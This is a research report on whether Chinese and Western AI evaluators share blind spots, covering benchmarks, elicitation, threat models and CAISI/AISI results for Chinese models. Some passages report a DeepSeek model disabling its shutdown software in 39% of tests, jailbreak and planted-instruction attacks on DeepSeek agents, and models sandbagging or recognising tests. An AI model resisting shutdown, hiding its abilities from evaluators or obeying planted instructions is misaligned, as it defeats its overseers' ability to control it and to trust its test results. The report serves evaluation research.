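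Jo and colleagues measured the correlation between language models in two collections of exam results, one with 72 models and the other with 451. When they allowed only for overall accuracy, the models seemed strongly correlated. When they also allowed for each question's difficulty, the correlations became much smaller, and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any pattern of agreement as the behaviour of independent models.

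Kohli did allow for difficulty, by sorting the sentence pairs according to how much the human annotators disagreed. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% with finer sorting. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that people find easy but most AI models get wrong counts as difficult under their method, though not under Kohli's. The two findings can therefore both be correct.

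The choice of null model makes no difference to the probability that both teams miss a danger. In the worked example, an analyst who allowed for whether each case was in the uncovered fifth would find no remaining correlation, but both teams would still miss 13% of the dangerous cases. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, varying difficulty causes the joint failures. Knight and Leveson also thought it didn't matter in operation why programs failed on the same input.

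The objection is stronger against the claim that shared benchmarks cause both sides to miss the same dangers. Some dangers may be hard to detect with any test that a laboratory could reasonably run. If so, two laboratories with completely separate tasks would still miss them, and giving up the shared benchmarks would help little. Finding that Chinese and Western teams miss the same cases would not by itself show which explanation is right.

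A second experiment by Jo and colleagues suggests a way to find out. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models hardly seemed correlated, because any question they all got wrong looked difficult. As models from other developers were added, some of those questions proved easier than they had seemed, and the correlation among OpenAI's models became visible. Likewise, if all the evaluators in a study use the same benchmarks, a danger those benchmarks leave out will look impossible to detect. To reveal the shared blind spot, the study would have to include evaluators who work in quite different ways.

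### How to measure the correlation between the two sides

Measuring shared blind spots directly would require a set of AI models whose dangerous capabilities researchers had already established by other means. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an error shared by all the judges in a panel can't be identified from their scores alone. If every judge rates an answer one point too high, the scores look the same as if the answer were one point better. Similarly, when two laboratories both pass a model in safety tests, their results can't show whether the model is safe or both have missed something.

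The outside evidence might come from trials in which people attempt a laboratory task with and without the model's help, using harmless materials. For cyber capabilities, it might come from attacks on realistic practice networks. Afrin and Shihab also show that mistakes in the outside evidence can look just like errors that the judges share, so they recommend two separate sources of evidence whose mistakes are unlikely to coincide.

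Chinese and Western teams would then test each model without seeing each other's results, and record which of the known dangers they detected. Researchers would calculate the share of dangerous cases that both teams missed and compare it with the product of the two miss rates. The difference estimates the covariance in the Littlewood–Miller formula. Results on the harmless models would show whether a team avoided misses only by flagging every model as dangerous.

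To find the cause, the teams could run the same public benchmark with their own prompts and tools, then with an identical set-up, and finally run tests that each team had written separately. If both sides missed fewer of the same cases with their own tests, the shared tasks would be the likely cause. If the change of set-up accounted for most of the difference, better elicitation would be the more useful remedy. Several teams on each side would need to take part, or a quirk of one team could be mistaken for a difference between China and the West.

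The study wouldn't have to be very large if misses were common. With 100 dangerous cases and a miss rate of 20% on each side, both sides would miss about 4 of the same cases, give or take 2, if their misses were independent, and 13 if they had an identical gap like the one in the worked example. With only 20 cases, the expected numbers would be about 1 and 3, too close to tell apart. The cases would also have to come from many different models, since one badly configured run could affect every result for a model.

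If each side missed only 1% of dangerous cases, however, and their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss the same case only once in 10,000 cases. Butler and Finelli describe a similar limit for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment can justify assuming that separate programs fail independently when failure rates are extremely low.

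It is unclear whether anyone has collected such data on Chinese and Western testing. Published scores can't replace it, because an overall score doesn't show which dangers a test missed. Open-weight models would be the easiest place to start, since teams on both sides could test identical copies.

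## The case that shared tests help and enough independence remains

One can argue that evaluators should keep using shared tests even if those tests produce shared blind spots. On this view, the tests let each side check the other's claims and give the two governments something they can safely discuss, while differences between the evaluators catch much of what the tests miss. The evidence comes from American evaluations of Chinese models, official statements and industry guidance. Nobody seems to have combined it into a single argument, so the overall case is this report's reconstruction.

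### A common yardstick

The Frontier Model Forum, a group of advanced-model developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) how its members use benchmarks to compare a new model with an earlier one. If the earlier model was safe enough to release and the new one scores consistently lower, the new one is probably safe enough too. The Forum lists LAB-Bench and WMDP among the commonly used benchmarks. When the test is public, anyone with access to both models can repeat the comparison.

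CAISI, the American government's testing centre, makes such comparisons for Chinese models. In September 2025 it published results for three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It has since tested models from Moonshot and Z.ai, and AISI, its British counterpart, joined it in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. The table gives the main cyber results.

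| Chinese model | Results published | Public test | Its score | Best American score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | December 2025 | Cybench | 35.5% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | December 2025 | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cybench | 40.0% | 73.5% (GPT-5) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (estimated from part of the test) | 71% (GPT-5.5) |
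| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 70.5% (GPT-5.5) |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 21.4% | 57.2% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 32% | 76.2% (average of leading models) |

CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. The American average in the last row comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

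CAISI's scores are stronger evidence of overlap on Cybench than xAI's statement that it uses the test. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also describes Cybench as widely adopted by AI companies.

Concordia AI's best Cybench score was far lower, at 40%, although its platform also covered GPT-5. If Concordia AI ran GPT-5 on Cybench, as seems likely, its result was at least 33 points below CAISI's, a difference of about 13 of 40 tasks.

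Cheating probably doesn't explain the difference. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's records for cases where a model succeeded by getting round the task, for example by finding the answer online. At least 0.3% of the Cybench records contained one. CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5, one for OpenAI's o3 and none for the DeepSeek and Alibaba models it checked. They could have missed some, but they would have had to miss a great many to explain a 33-point difference.

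Differences in elicitation are a more likely cause. Someone relying on Concordia AI's figure would have thought the best models could solve 16 of the tasks, but GPT-5 solved about 29 in CAISI's set-up. An underestimate of this size could lead an evaluator to pass a dangerous model. The discrepancy is visible only because both organisations used the same tasks, and it is the best evidence that shared tests help.

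A shared test can also help analysts compare results from tests that the two sides don't share. CAISI combines its scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. In CAISI's version, a model of ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

CAISI converts the models' abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) put GPT-5.5 at 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

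CAISI still includes older Cybench results in these estimates. Shanghai AI Lab has run both Cybench and its own PACEbench, so an analyst could in principle use Cybench to put PACEbench and CAISI's newer tests on one scale. This would require comparable test conditions, and the discrepancy over GPT-5 suggests that the conditions are not yet comparable.

CAISI also uses public tests to check developers' claims. Before publishing its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to make sure it was running the model properly. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2.

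### What repeating a test cannot find

The best reply is that repeating a test catches mistakes in how it was run but doesn't fix gaps in the test itself. CAISI's own work on DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrates this. DeepSeek's figures suggested that the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI concluded that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's evidence for the lower estimate came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose tasks were not public.

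CAISI built PortBench to test whether a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On GPQA-Diamond, the same three models scored 90%, 91% and 96%. If CAISI had only repeated DeepSeek's chosen tests, it would have confirmed the figures and missed most of the gap. DeepSeek may have picked tests that suited its model, or some of the public tasks may have been in the model's training data. To guard against bias in its own selection, CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results.

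Item response theory doesn't remove this problem either. CAISI's version gives each model a single ability score for all the tasks in the analysis. A model with ordinary skills and one unusual, dangerous skill will look ordinary unless some of the tasks test that skill.

Shared tests are also of limited use when developers publish few results to compare. Z.ai published no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI had no claims to check in those areas. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which looked for safety results in public documents on 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies. It found results for 31 releases (3.6%), only nine of which had results published by the time of launch. SemiAnalysis stresses that companies may have run tests without publishing the results.

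Chinese and Western evaluators share the most tests in biology, but CAISI's published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include none from WMDP, LAB-Bench or BioLP-Bench. The direct comparisons are instead in cyber, and even there both CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab have moved on from Cybench, which CAISI now classes as a historical benchmark.

### Tests that both governments can discuss

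Supporters of shared tests can answer that better tests exist but can't be released safely. A reader may learn something dangerous from a good question about modifying a pathogen, and both AISI and WMDP have withheld sensitive material.

Secrecy also helps keep test results reliable. If CAISI gave PortBench to a Chinese counterpart, it could no longer be confident that Chinese developers had kept the tasks out of their training data. Chinese evaluators would have the same worry about giving their private tasks to Americans. Anyone who reads the questions could also learn which routes to harm the evaluators take seriously, and possibly which ones they have overlooked.

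Ties to the security services make an exchange harder still. CAISI, which has a new name according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, develops evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with intelligence agencies. Its duties include looking for hidden malicious behaviour in the systems of "adversaries". An agency with such partners is unlikely to send its best test material to Beijing, though it is unclear whether either government has ever formally refused an exchange.

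Public tests avoid these problems because officials and scientists from both countries can name a task, compare how their models did on it and argue about whether it matters without revealing secrets.

Joint testing has so far mostly brought allies together. China was not a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States, Britain and other governments launched in November 2024. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes joint work by two close partners using a public benchmark. Even then, the reported ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 rose from 21.4% in CAISI's assessment to 24% in the joint one two weeks later. Different settings could easily explain such a small change, but it gives an idea of how much scores can vary between evaluators who cooperate closely.

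The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a White House fact sheet that promised talks on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting serious incidents, but the article doesn't mention testing. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the speech similarly.

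Bessent was describing an expectation, a week before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether the leaders discussed testing there. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included even that agreement.

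"Best practices" could cover a lot without involving hazardous material. Hamin and Edelman suggest that evaluators check their test records for cheating, close loopholes in the tasks, and agree on what a model may do during each benchmark. If Concordia AI and CAISI followed the same rules on internet access, time and attempts, they could at least find out why their Cybench scores differ.

The weakness of this argument is that a test may be easy to discuss because it leaves out the most worrying parts. Two governments could agree fully on WMDP and still learn little about the hazardous steps that its questions don't cover. Both governments can also benefit from a private test without exchanging it. An evaluator can run its private tasks on the other country's open-weight models and publish only the scores, as CAISI did with PortBench.

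The other country then has to take those scores on trust, which is difficult when they come from a rival. Public tests can help. A Chinese scientist can't check CAISI's PortBench result for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but can check its GPQA-Diamond score. If that score is right, CAISI probably ran the model competently. A shared test used this way is mainly a check on the evaluator, and its gaps matter less because evaluators use other tests to look for danger.

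### Rivals as testers

The two sides also differ in their staff, models and elicitation methods, and each has reasons to look for faults in the other's work. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to a translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

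This kind of pressure does uncover faults. In the September 2025 evaluation, when CAISI used a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions CAISI had planted to divert them from their tasks.

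The think tank's report has a more direct example of one side covering the other's gap. It lists a score of 38.6% for DeepSeek-R1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with a human average of 22.6%. Shanghai AI Lab also tested DeepSeek models, but could not obtain that test. Readers of both sets of results therefore learn something about DeepSeek's ability in practical virology that the lab could not measure.

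Chinese organisations also test Chinese models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on a DeepSeek model in October 2026, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. DeepSeek gave the group no money or special access.

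The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has run its own AI safety benchmark since April 2024. Its 2026 round also assesses how autonomously AI systems write code, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT's and Fangcun's programmes both go beyond the four shared benchmarks, although Fangcun's results concern how a model behaves under supervision rather than whether it could help someone build a weapon.

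However, rivalry doesn't always push evaluators towards finding danger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the September 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Evaluators have less reason to draw out the full ability of a rival's models if their superiors want to hear that those models are weak. CAISI guarded against this by using developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it also used a prompt from Z.ai, because scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt.

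The two sides also have unequal access to models. CAISI can run Chinese open-weight models on its own machines. It tested the capabilities of leading American models using versions with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Chinese evaluators presumably have to use the public versions of these American models, and could mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Their results would then be a weak check on the models that score highest in cyber.

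How much the models themselves differ is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can "differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", but in the same report it attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. American security agencies made a similar accusation in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). They were describing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. If distillation is widespread, the two countries' models may share more abilities than their separate origins suggest, and testers working on different models would be less likely to find different dangers.

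The strongest objection is that a motive to find a danger does not help an evaluator who has no test for it. CAISI had good reason to examine GLM-5.2 closely, and it built a private set of sensitive biology questions for its safeguard tests. These tests measured whether the model would answer and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions than the American models did, but a reader can't tell from those results alone whether its answers were useful or confidently wrong. The American government may have classified tests that settle the question, but nobody outside the government can count them as evidence that this gap in testing is closed.

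### What would make the argument succeed

This view holds only if other tests cover the gaps in the public ones. Being private or written by a rival doesn't guarantee that. A private set of multiple-choice questions could leave out practical troubleshooting just as a public set does.

The joint test of Kimi K3 comes close to providing the evidence supporters need. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Someone who saw only the ExploitBench results might have concluded that Kimi K3 posed little danger in cyberattacks.

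AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. This test also has gaps, since the network had no active defenders, but they are different from ExploitBench's.

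The published evidence contains no equivalent for biology or chemistry. DeepSeek-R1's virology score is a start, but it comes from a knowledge test of an early 2025 model. A closer match would be a laboratory trial of a current Chinese model that Chinese and Western testers have both already scored on LAB-Bench or BioLP-Bench.

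## The case that shared assumptions matter more than shared datasets

If Chinese and Western evaluators gave up their shared benchmarks and wrote new questions separately, they might still miss the same dangers. Both sides would choose their questions using threat models, run them in software, and rely on much the same research. On this view, agreement between the two sides is weak evidence mainly because of these shared assumptions, and separate datasets would help only a little. Support for this view comes from Shanghai AI Lab's account of how it chose its tests and from Western work on biosecurity, though none of these sources contains the full argument.

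The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment all worked from one specification. In a safety test, the specification is the threat model, which lists the dangers to test for. Teams that start from the same threat model will all leave out any danger it omits, however independently they work afterwards.

How much this matters depends on what causes the gaps. The table shows how often two teams would both miss a dangerous case, using the miss rates from the earlier worked example (80% in the uncovered fifth of the field and 5% elsewhere). It assumes that separately written questions leave different parts of the field uncovered.

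| Origin of the uncovered fifth | Same questions | Separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely the choice of questions | 0.13 | 0.0175 |
| Half the questions, half the threat model | 0.13 | 0.074 |
| Entirely the threat model | 0.13 | 0.13 |

In the middle row, both tests omit the same tenth of the field, and each omits another tenth that the other covers, so the probability is 0.1 × 0.80² + 0.2 × (0.05 × 0.80) + 0.7 × 0.05². The numbers are invented to illustrate the dispute. Using separate questions removes only the part of the shared gap that came from using the same questions.

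### Borrowed threat models

Shanghai AI Lab analyses each risk with its own scheme, which considers the environment in which someone would use the model, the source of the threat, and the abilities the model would need. For biology, much of the content came from *The Near-Term Impact of AI on Biological Misuse*, a 2024 analysis by Rose and colleagues published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The table shows the types of attacker and the ratings that the lab took from this analysis.

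| Attacker | Resources | Help from expert-level knowledge | Help from laboratory troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately capable group | Hundreds of researchers, good but not the best facilities | Considerable | Moderate |
| Somewhat capable group | Tens of researchers, perhaps a university laboratory | Considerable | Significant |
| Highly skilled individual | Postdoctoral expertise, limited access to facilities | Considerable | Significant |
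| Novice | Less than undergraduate knowledge, basic equipment at home | Moderate | Significant |

These ratings are experts' hypotheses, not measurements. The list also has no category for a government programme with world-class scientists. Evaluators in any country who start from this list will concentrate on the same attackers and the same two abilities, even if they write entirely new questions.

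Rose and colleagues wrote only about biology. The lab acknowledges this but applies an analogous framework to chemistry, where it is most worried about novices and highly skilled individuals. Any mistake in the original framework could therefore carry over to chemistry.

The lab divides a biological attack into six stages: having the idea, designing the agent, acquiring materials, building the weapon, releasing it and amplifying the effect. For these stages, it cites the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues (2025), which is international rather than purely Western, and a December 2024 brief by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum consulted experts from its member companies and from outside for the brief, and hoped to build a "preliminary consensus" on how to test AI models in biology.

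*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) uses a similar chain, taken from a 2020 paper by Sandberg and Nelson, which runs from a malicious intention through an idea, genetic data and a living pathogen to testing and release. Nelson also wrote the London analysis with three others. An evaluator who consults several of these documents may therefore be getting fewer independent opinions than there are documents.

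In cyber, the lab wrote its own benchmark, PACEbench, but still borrowed the threat model. It cites Google for the distinction between AI that helps a human attacker and AI that attacks by itself. For the second kind, it wanted to test a full "kill chain", the sequence of steps in a cyberattack, and it refers readers to the version published by the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. If that kill chain leaves out an important kind of attack, PACEbench may well leave it out too, so it may be a less independent check than it appears.

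### Capabilities without benchmarks

Shanghai AI Lab set aside three abilities "due to the absence of standardized benchmarks": autonomous biological research, the use of specialised biological software, and the abilities of biological foundation models, which are large models that could combine many biological functions in one interface.

The lab calls these abilities critical areas for future assessment and warns that they could give attackers a qualitatively different level of help, but it had no ready-made way to measure them. Like other evaluators, it assumes that an automated benchmark is an acceptable first measure of danger.

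This assumption can remove a danger from the results without anyone deciding that it is unimportant. The lab listed worrying abilities, then kept only those it found benchmarks for. An ability without a benchmark does not lower the lab's safety score or appear in it as an unknown. Two models that answer the benchmark questions equally well get the same score, even if only one could run a research project by itself.

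Western developers have the same limited choice of benchmarks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they use LAB-Bench and WMDP because these benchmarks measure proxies for abilities that matter in biological threat models. So the threat models influence which benchmarks people build, and the available benchmarks then determine which parts of the threat models anyone tests.

The Forum also describes how tests can miss dangers. Many tests look for a bottleneck, a step that most attackers couldn't get past without a model's help. If experts choose the wrong bottleneck, a model may fail the test and still be dangerous. For example, a model that is poor at inventing new biological threats might help an attacker in some other way. Testers also usually examine one model at a time, so they can miss what an attacker could do by using one model for ideas and another for the practical details.

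The omitted abilities have become harder to ignore since the lab's report. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents and biological tools may have capabilities together that are not apparent when evaluators test either alone. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Moulange, who co-wrote the London analysis, expects people to start sending their biological questions to AI agents soon. The article adds that the line between language models and specialised biological design tools is already starting to blur.

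But a shortage of benchmarks is not permanent. The lab built PACEbench for cyber, although for biology, which Concordia AI evaluated, the two organisations relied on published tests. SecureBio's ABLE, which includes protein-design tasks, now covers part of the gap, and AISI writes many of its own biology tests. The shortage therefore restricts evaluators who depend on public benchmarks much more than those who can write their own, and some Western evaluators do not share the Chinese organisations' gap.

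### Inspect as a shared harness

Shanghai AI Lab ran Cybench, all its biology and chemistry tests, and two general tests of AI agents in Inspect, AISI's harness. It ran most of its other general tests, including coding and mathematics, in OpenCompass, a separate open-source harness.

A fault in Inspect could affect both sides even if they had no questions in common. Suppose the software failed to recognise one in twenty correct answers because of how the model formatted them. Human experts score 79% on LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA questions, but a model that was just as good would score only about 75%. Evaluators in both countries would conclude that it was still below expert level, and comparing their scores would not reveal the mistake.

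Default settings can have a similar effect. For Cybench, the lab chose the number of runs, the number of flags the agent could submit and the maximum number of messages, and left every other setting at its default. Anyone else who accepts those defaults makes the same choices, perhaps without noticing.

Some test settings have little effect on the results. Allowing one flag submission instead of three would have changed at most seven of the lab's 840 runs, because the agents solved a task in 90 runs and their first submission was correct in 83 of those. A tight limit on messages could have a larger effect, because it stops an agent that is still working.

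Automatic graders may also cause shared errors. In BioLP-Bench, a separate AI model checks whether the tested model has found the critical mistake in a procedure. If that grader rejects correct explanations in unfamiliar wording, every laboratory that uses it will underrate the same models. Kohli's results with a panel of AI judges suggest that switching to another company's model as the grader might not fully solve the problem.

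A common harness also has advantages. The Frontier Model Forum says developers run and score the same benchmarks inconsistently, which makes their results hard to compare, and Inspect reduces that problem. Its code is open, so users in any country can find a fault, and everyone who updates the software gets the correction. Evaluators still have to rerun their tests to correct scores they have already published. The shared harness seems a smaller worry than the shared threat models, because it is far easier to check software for faults than to check whether a list of possible attacks is complete.

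### Models that recognise a test

The tested model can itself cause Chinese and Western evaluators to make the same mistake. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently when tested, its results may mislead every evaluator, whichever questions and software they use.

A model can sometimes easily recognise a test. In its Cybench runs, Shanghai AI Lab tells the model that it is a top capture-the-flag player and is about to receive a challenge. A list of multiple-choice questions about viruses also doesn't look much like a request from a real user.

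If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the results can be wrong in either direction. The model might hide its ability to avoid restrictions, and the test would miss it. Or it might help with an attack that it knows is an exercise, although it would refuse to help with a real one. Anyone who expected the same behavior in real use would then overestimate the danger.

Western developers have reported finding remarks in some of their models' written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) found that language models can also underperform on evaluations on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Shanghai AI Lab cites that study and tested for sandbagging in its work on strategic deception and scheming, an area where it placed several reasoning models beyond its early-warning threshold.

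None of this shows that models have hidden dangerous biological or cyber abilities from both Chinese and Western evaluators. To do that, a model would have to meet three separate conditions: notice the test, be able to underperform and choose to underperform. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects sandbagging or a refusal rather than a lack of ability, and to compare results from different kinds of assessment. This advice also supports using more varied tests, since a model that recognises a quiz as a test might not recognise a realistic task as one.

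### Whether the assumptions are really shared

Shanghai AI Lab has not simply copied a Western list of dangers. It also tests collusion, in which several AI agents work together to defraud people, and self-replication, in which an agent copies itself and everything it needs to run onto other machines without human supervision. Its February 2026 update adds a test of whether agents replicate themselves when repeatedly threatened with termination. The update also examines "misevolution", in which agents pick up unsafe habits as they add to their own memories and tools.

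This is good evidence that the lab makes its own judgements about which dangers to study. Self-replication is the weaker example, because Western researchers study it too. The lab cites their RepliBench test alongside Chinese work by Pan and colleagues. More importantly, these additions concern how AI agents behave, so they don't fill any of the gaps in biology, where the lab borrowed most.

Agreement on threat models may also reflect the facts. Anyone who wants to attack people with a pathogen has to obtain it, grow it and release it, so Chinese and Western experts would probably describe similar stages even if they had never read each other's work. Similar lists of stages are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that one side borrowed the other's assumptions.

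This reply works better for the stages of an attack than for judgements about which attackers and abilities matter most. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* recommends numerical estimates partly because they show which core premises experts disagree on. It examines only individuals or very small groups who engineer viruses to cause an epidemic, and stresses that anthrax and state biological weapons programmes need separate analysis. Agreement about which attackers and abilities matter most could easily come from reading the same few documents.

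Two of the people behind the borrowed threat model, Nelson and Rose, introduced an earlier study of AI and biological weapons in *Report launch*. They warned there that without a calibrated understanding, people may either overstate the risks or fail to recognise them. Shanghai AI Lab is similarly cautious, and says its thresholds are only a preliminary reference until someone does more thorough threat modelling.

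### Separating the two explanations

The joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and CAISI provides some evidence that, at least in cyber, a different dataset can reveal a danger without any change in the evaluators' basic assumptions. The simulated company network revealed a danger that ExploitBench did not. The same two institutes ran both tests in one assessment, so the difference probably came from the tasks rather than from a new threat model. The Shanghai evaluation, however, suggests that assumptions matter in biology, because new questions about knowledge and troubleshooting would not have covered the three abilities it left out.

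The joint study outlined earlier, in which both sides test models with known dangerous capabilities, could separate the two explanations if some of those capabilities lay outside the usual threat models and the study added a third stage. The teams would first use shared questions, then write separate questions based on the same threat model, and finally write questions from threat models that each side had developed without consulting the other. Most of the joint misses should disappear in the second stage if shared datasets are the main problem, but should remain until the third if shared assumptions are.

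In the example where the questions and the threat model each cause half of the gap, 100 dangerous cases would produce about 13 joint misses with shared questions, 7 with separate questions, and 2 with separate threat models that had different gaps. Random variation could easily obscure the difference between 13 and 7, so a convincing study would need several hundred cases.

Researchers could check the other common causes with less effort. They could run the same tasks on the same model in Inspect and in separately written software, and examine every answer that the two programs scored differently. To test for evaluation awareness, they could present the same task once as an exam question and once as an ordinary request for help, using a harmless task so that refusals would not affect the result.

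Asking Chinese biosecurity specialists who have not read the London analysis to rank the same AI abilities could help show whether the two sides' threat models agree because of the facts or because one borrowed from the other. A similar ranking would suggest that the borrowed one reflects the facts, although specialists everywhere may have learned from the same textbooks. If suitable public benchmarks become available and the next round of Chinese biology tests then includes agents that use biological tools, the shortage of benchmarks was probably the main obstacle to testing them.

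## What the common biology and chemistry tests leave out

The shared biology tests can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. They mostly measure what a model knows and whether it can spot a mistake in a written procedure, and a model can look strong on one and weak on the other. DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight Chinese model, is a good example because both Chinese and Western labs have tested it. Shanghai AI Lab ran the public tests unchanged. OpenAI ran a harder version of ProtocolQA, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), when it compared its own open-weight models with Chinese ones.

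| Test | Form of answer | Tester | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Multiple choice | Shanghai AI Lab | 86.3% | 60.5% |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | Shanghai AI Lab | 76.9% | 79.0% |
| ProtocolQA, rewritten | Written | OpenAI | Below 42% | 42% (median) |
| BioLP-Bench | Written | Shanghai AI Lab | 20.9% | 38.4% |

### Recognising an answer and producing one

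Each multiple-choice question in ProtocolQA describes a procedure that gave a disappointing result and includes the right correction among the options, so a model only has to recognise it. When OpenAI removed the options from all 108 questions, models had to work out what had gone wrong and write the correction themselves. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and over a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42% on this version, and their consensus answers scored 54%. Every model in the comparison scored lower than both.

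The drop probably comes from the change in format rather than poor elicitation, because the human score fell too, from 79% to 42%. That comparison is rough, since different people took the two versions. On the multiple-choice version, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored only about two questions below the experts, and Shanghai AI Lab concluded that models were rapidly approaching the ability to give expert-level guidance on failed experiments. OpenAI's result makes that conclusion doubtful.

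BioLP-Bench and ProtocolQA rank OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-0528 in opposite orders, which the lab's combined safety score doesn't show. On BioLP-Bench, o4-mini found the mistake in 45.1% of cases, more than twice DeepSeek's share, but on ProtocolQA it scored 64.8%, 12 points below DeepSeek. The reversal may be due to the form of the answers or to the AI grader that BioLP-Bench uses.

On BioLP-Bench, o4-mini outperforms human experts at finding errors. But the benchmark's experts needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and some hands-on laboratory experience, a lower bar than OpenAI set for its nineteen scientists. In the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI also found that o4-mini and three other models scored above the experts on BioLP-Bench.

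A model can also do well on knowledge questions and be almost useless at troubleshooting. Llama-3.1-8b, a small model from Meta, scored 71.6% on WMDP's biology questions, 11 points above the experts, but 2.3% on BioLP-Bench. The lab's 18 models scored from 71.6% to 87.7% on WMDP and from 2.3% to 45.1% on BioLP-Bench. WMDP is close to saturation, since it hardly separates models that differ enormously on BioLP-Bench. Evaluators still use it, and *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores between 78% and 86% for four open models, all far above the expert figure.

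### How elicitation changes the scores

Shanghai AI Lab describes its biology tests as "low-elicitation", and its own results show that such tests can understate a model's ability. When allowed to reason at length before answering, Alibaba's Qwen-3-8b rose from 29.6% to 52.8% on ProtocolQA, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 63.0% to 73.2%. The lab tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with this reasoning off, and it still scored 44.6% on BioLP-Bench, so its full ability was probably higher.

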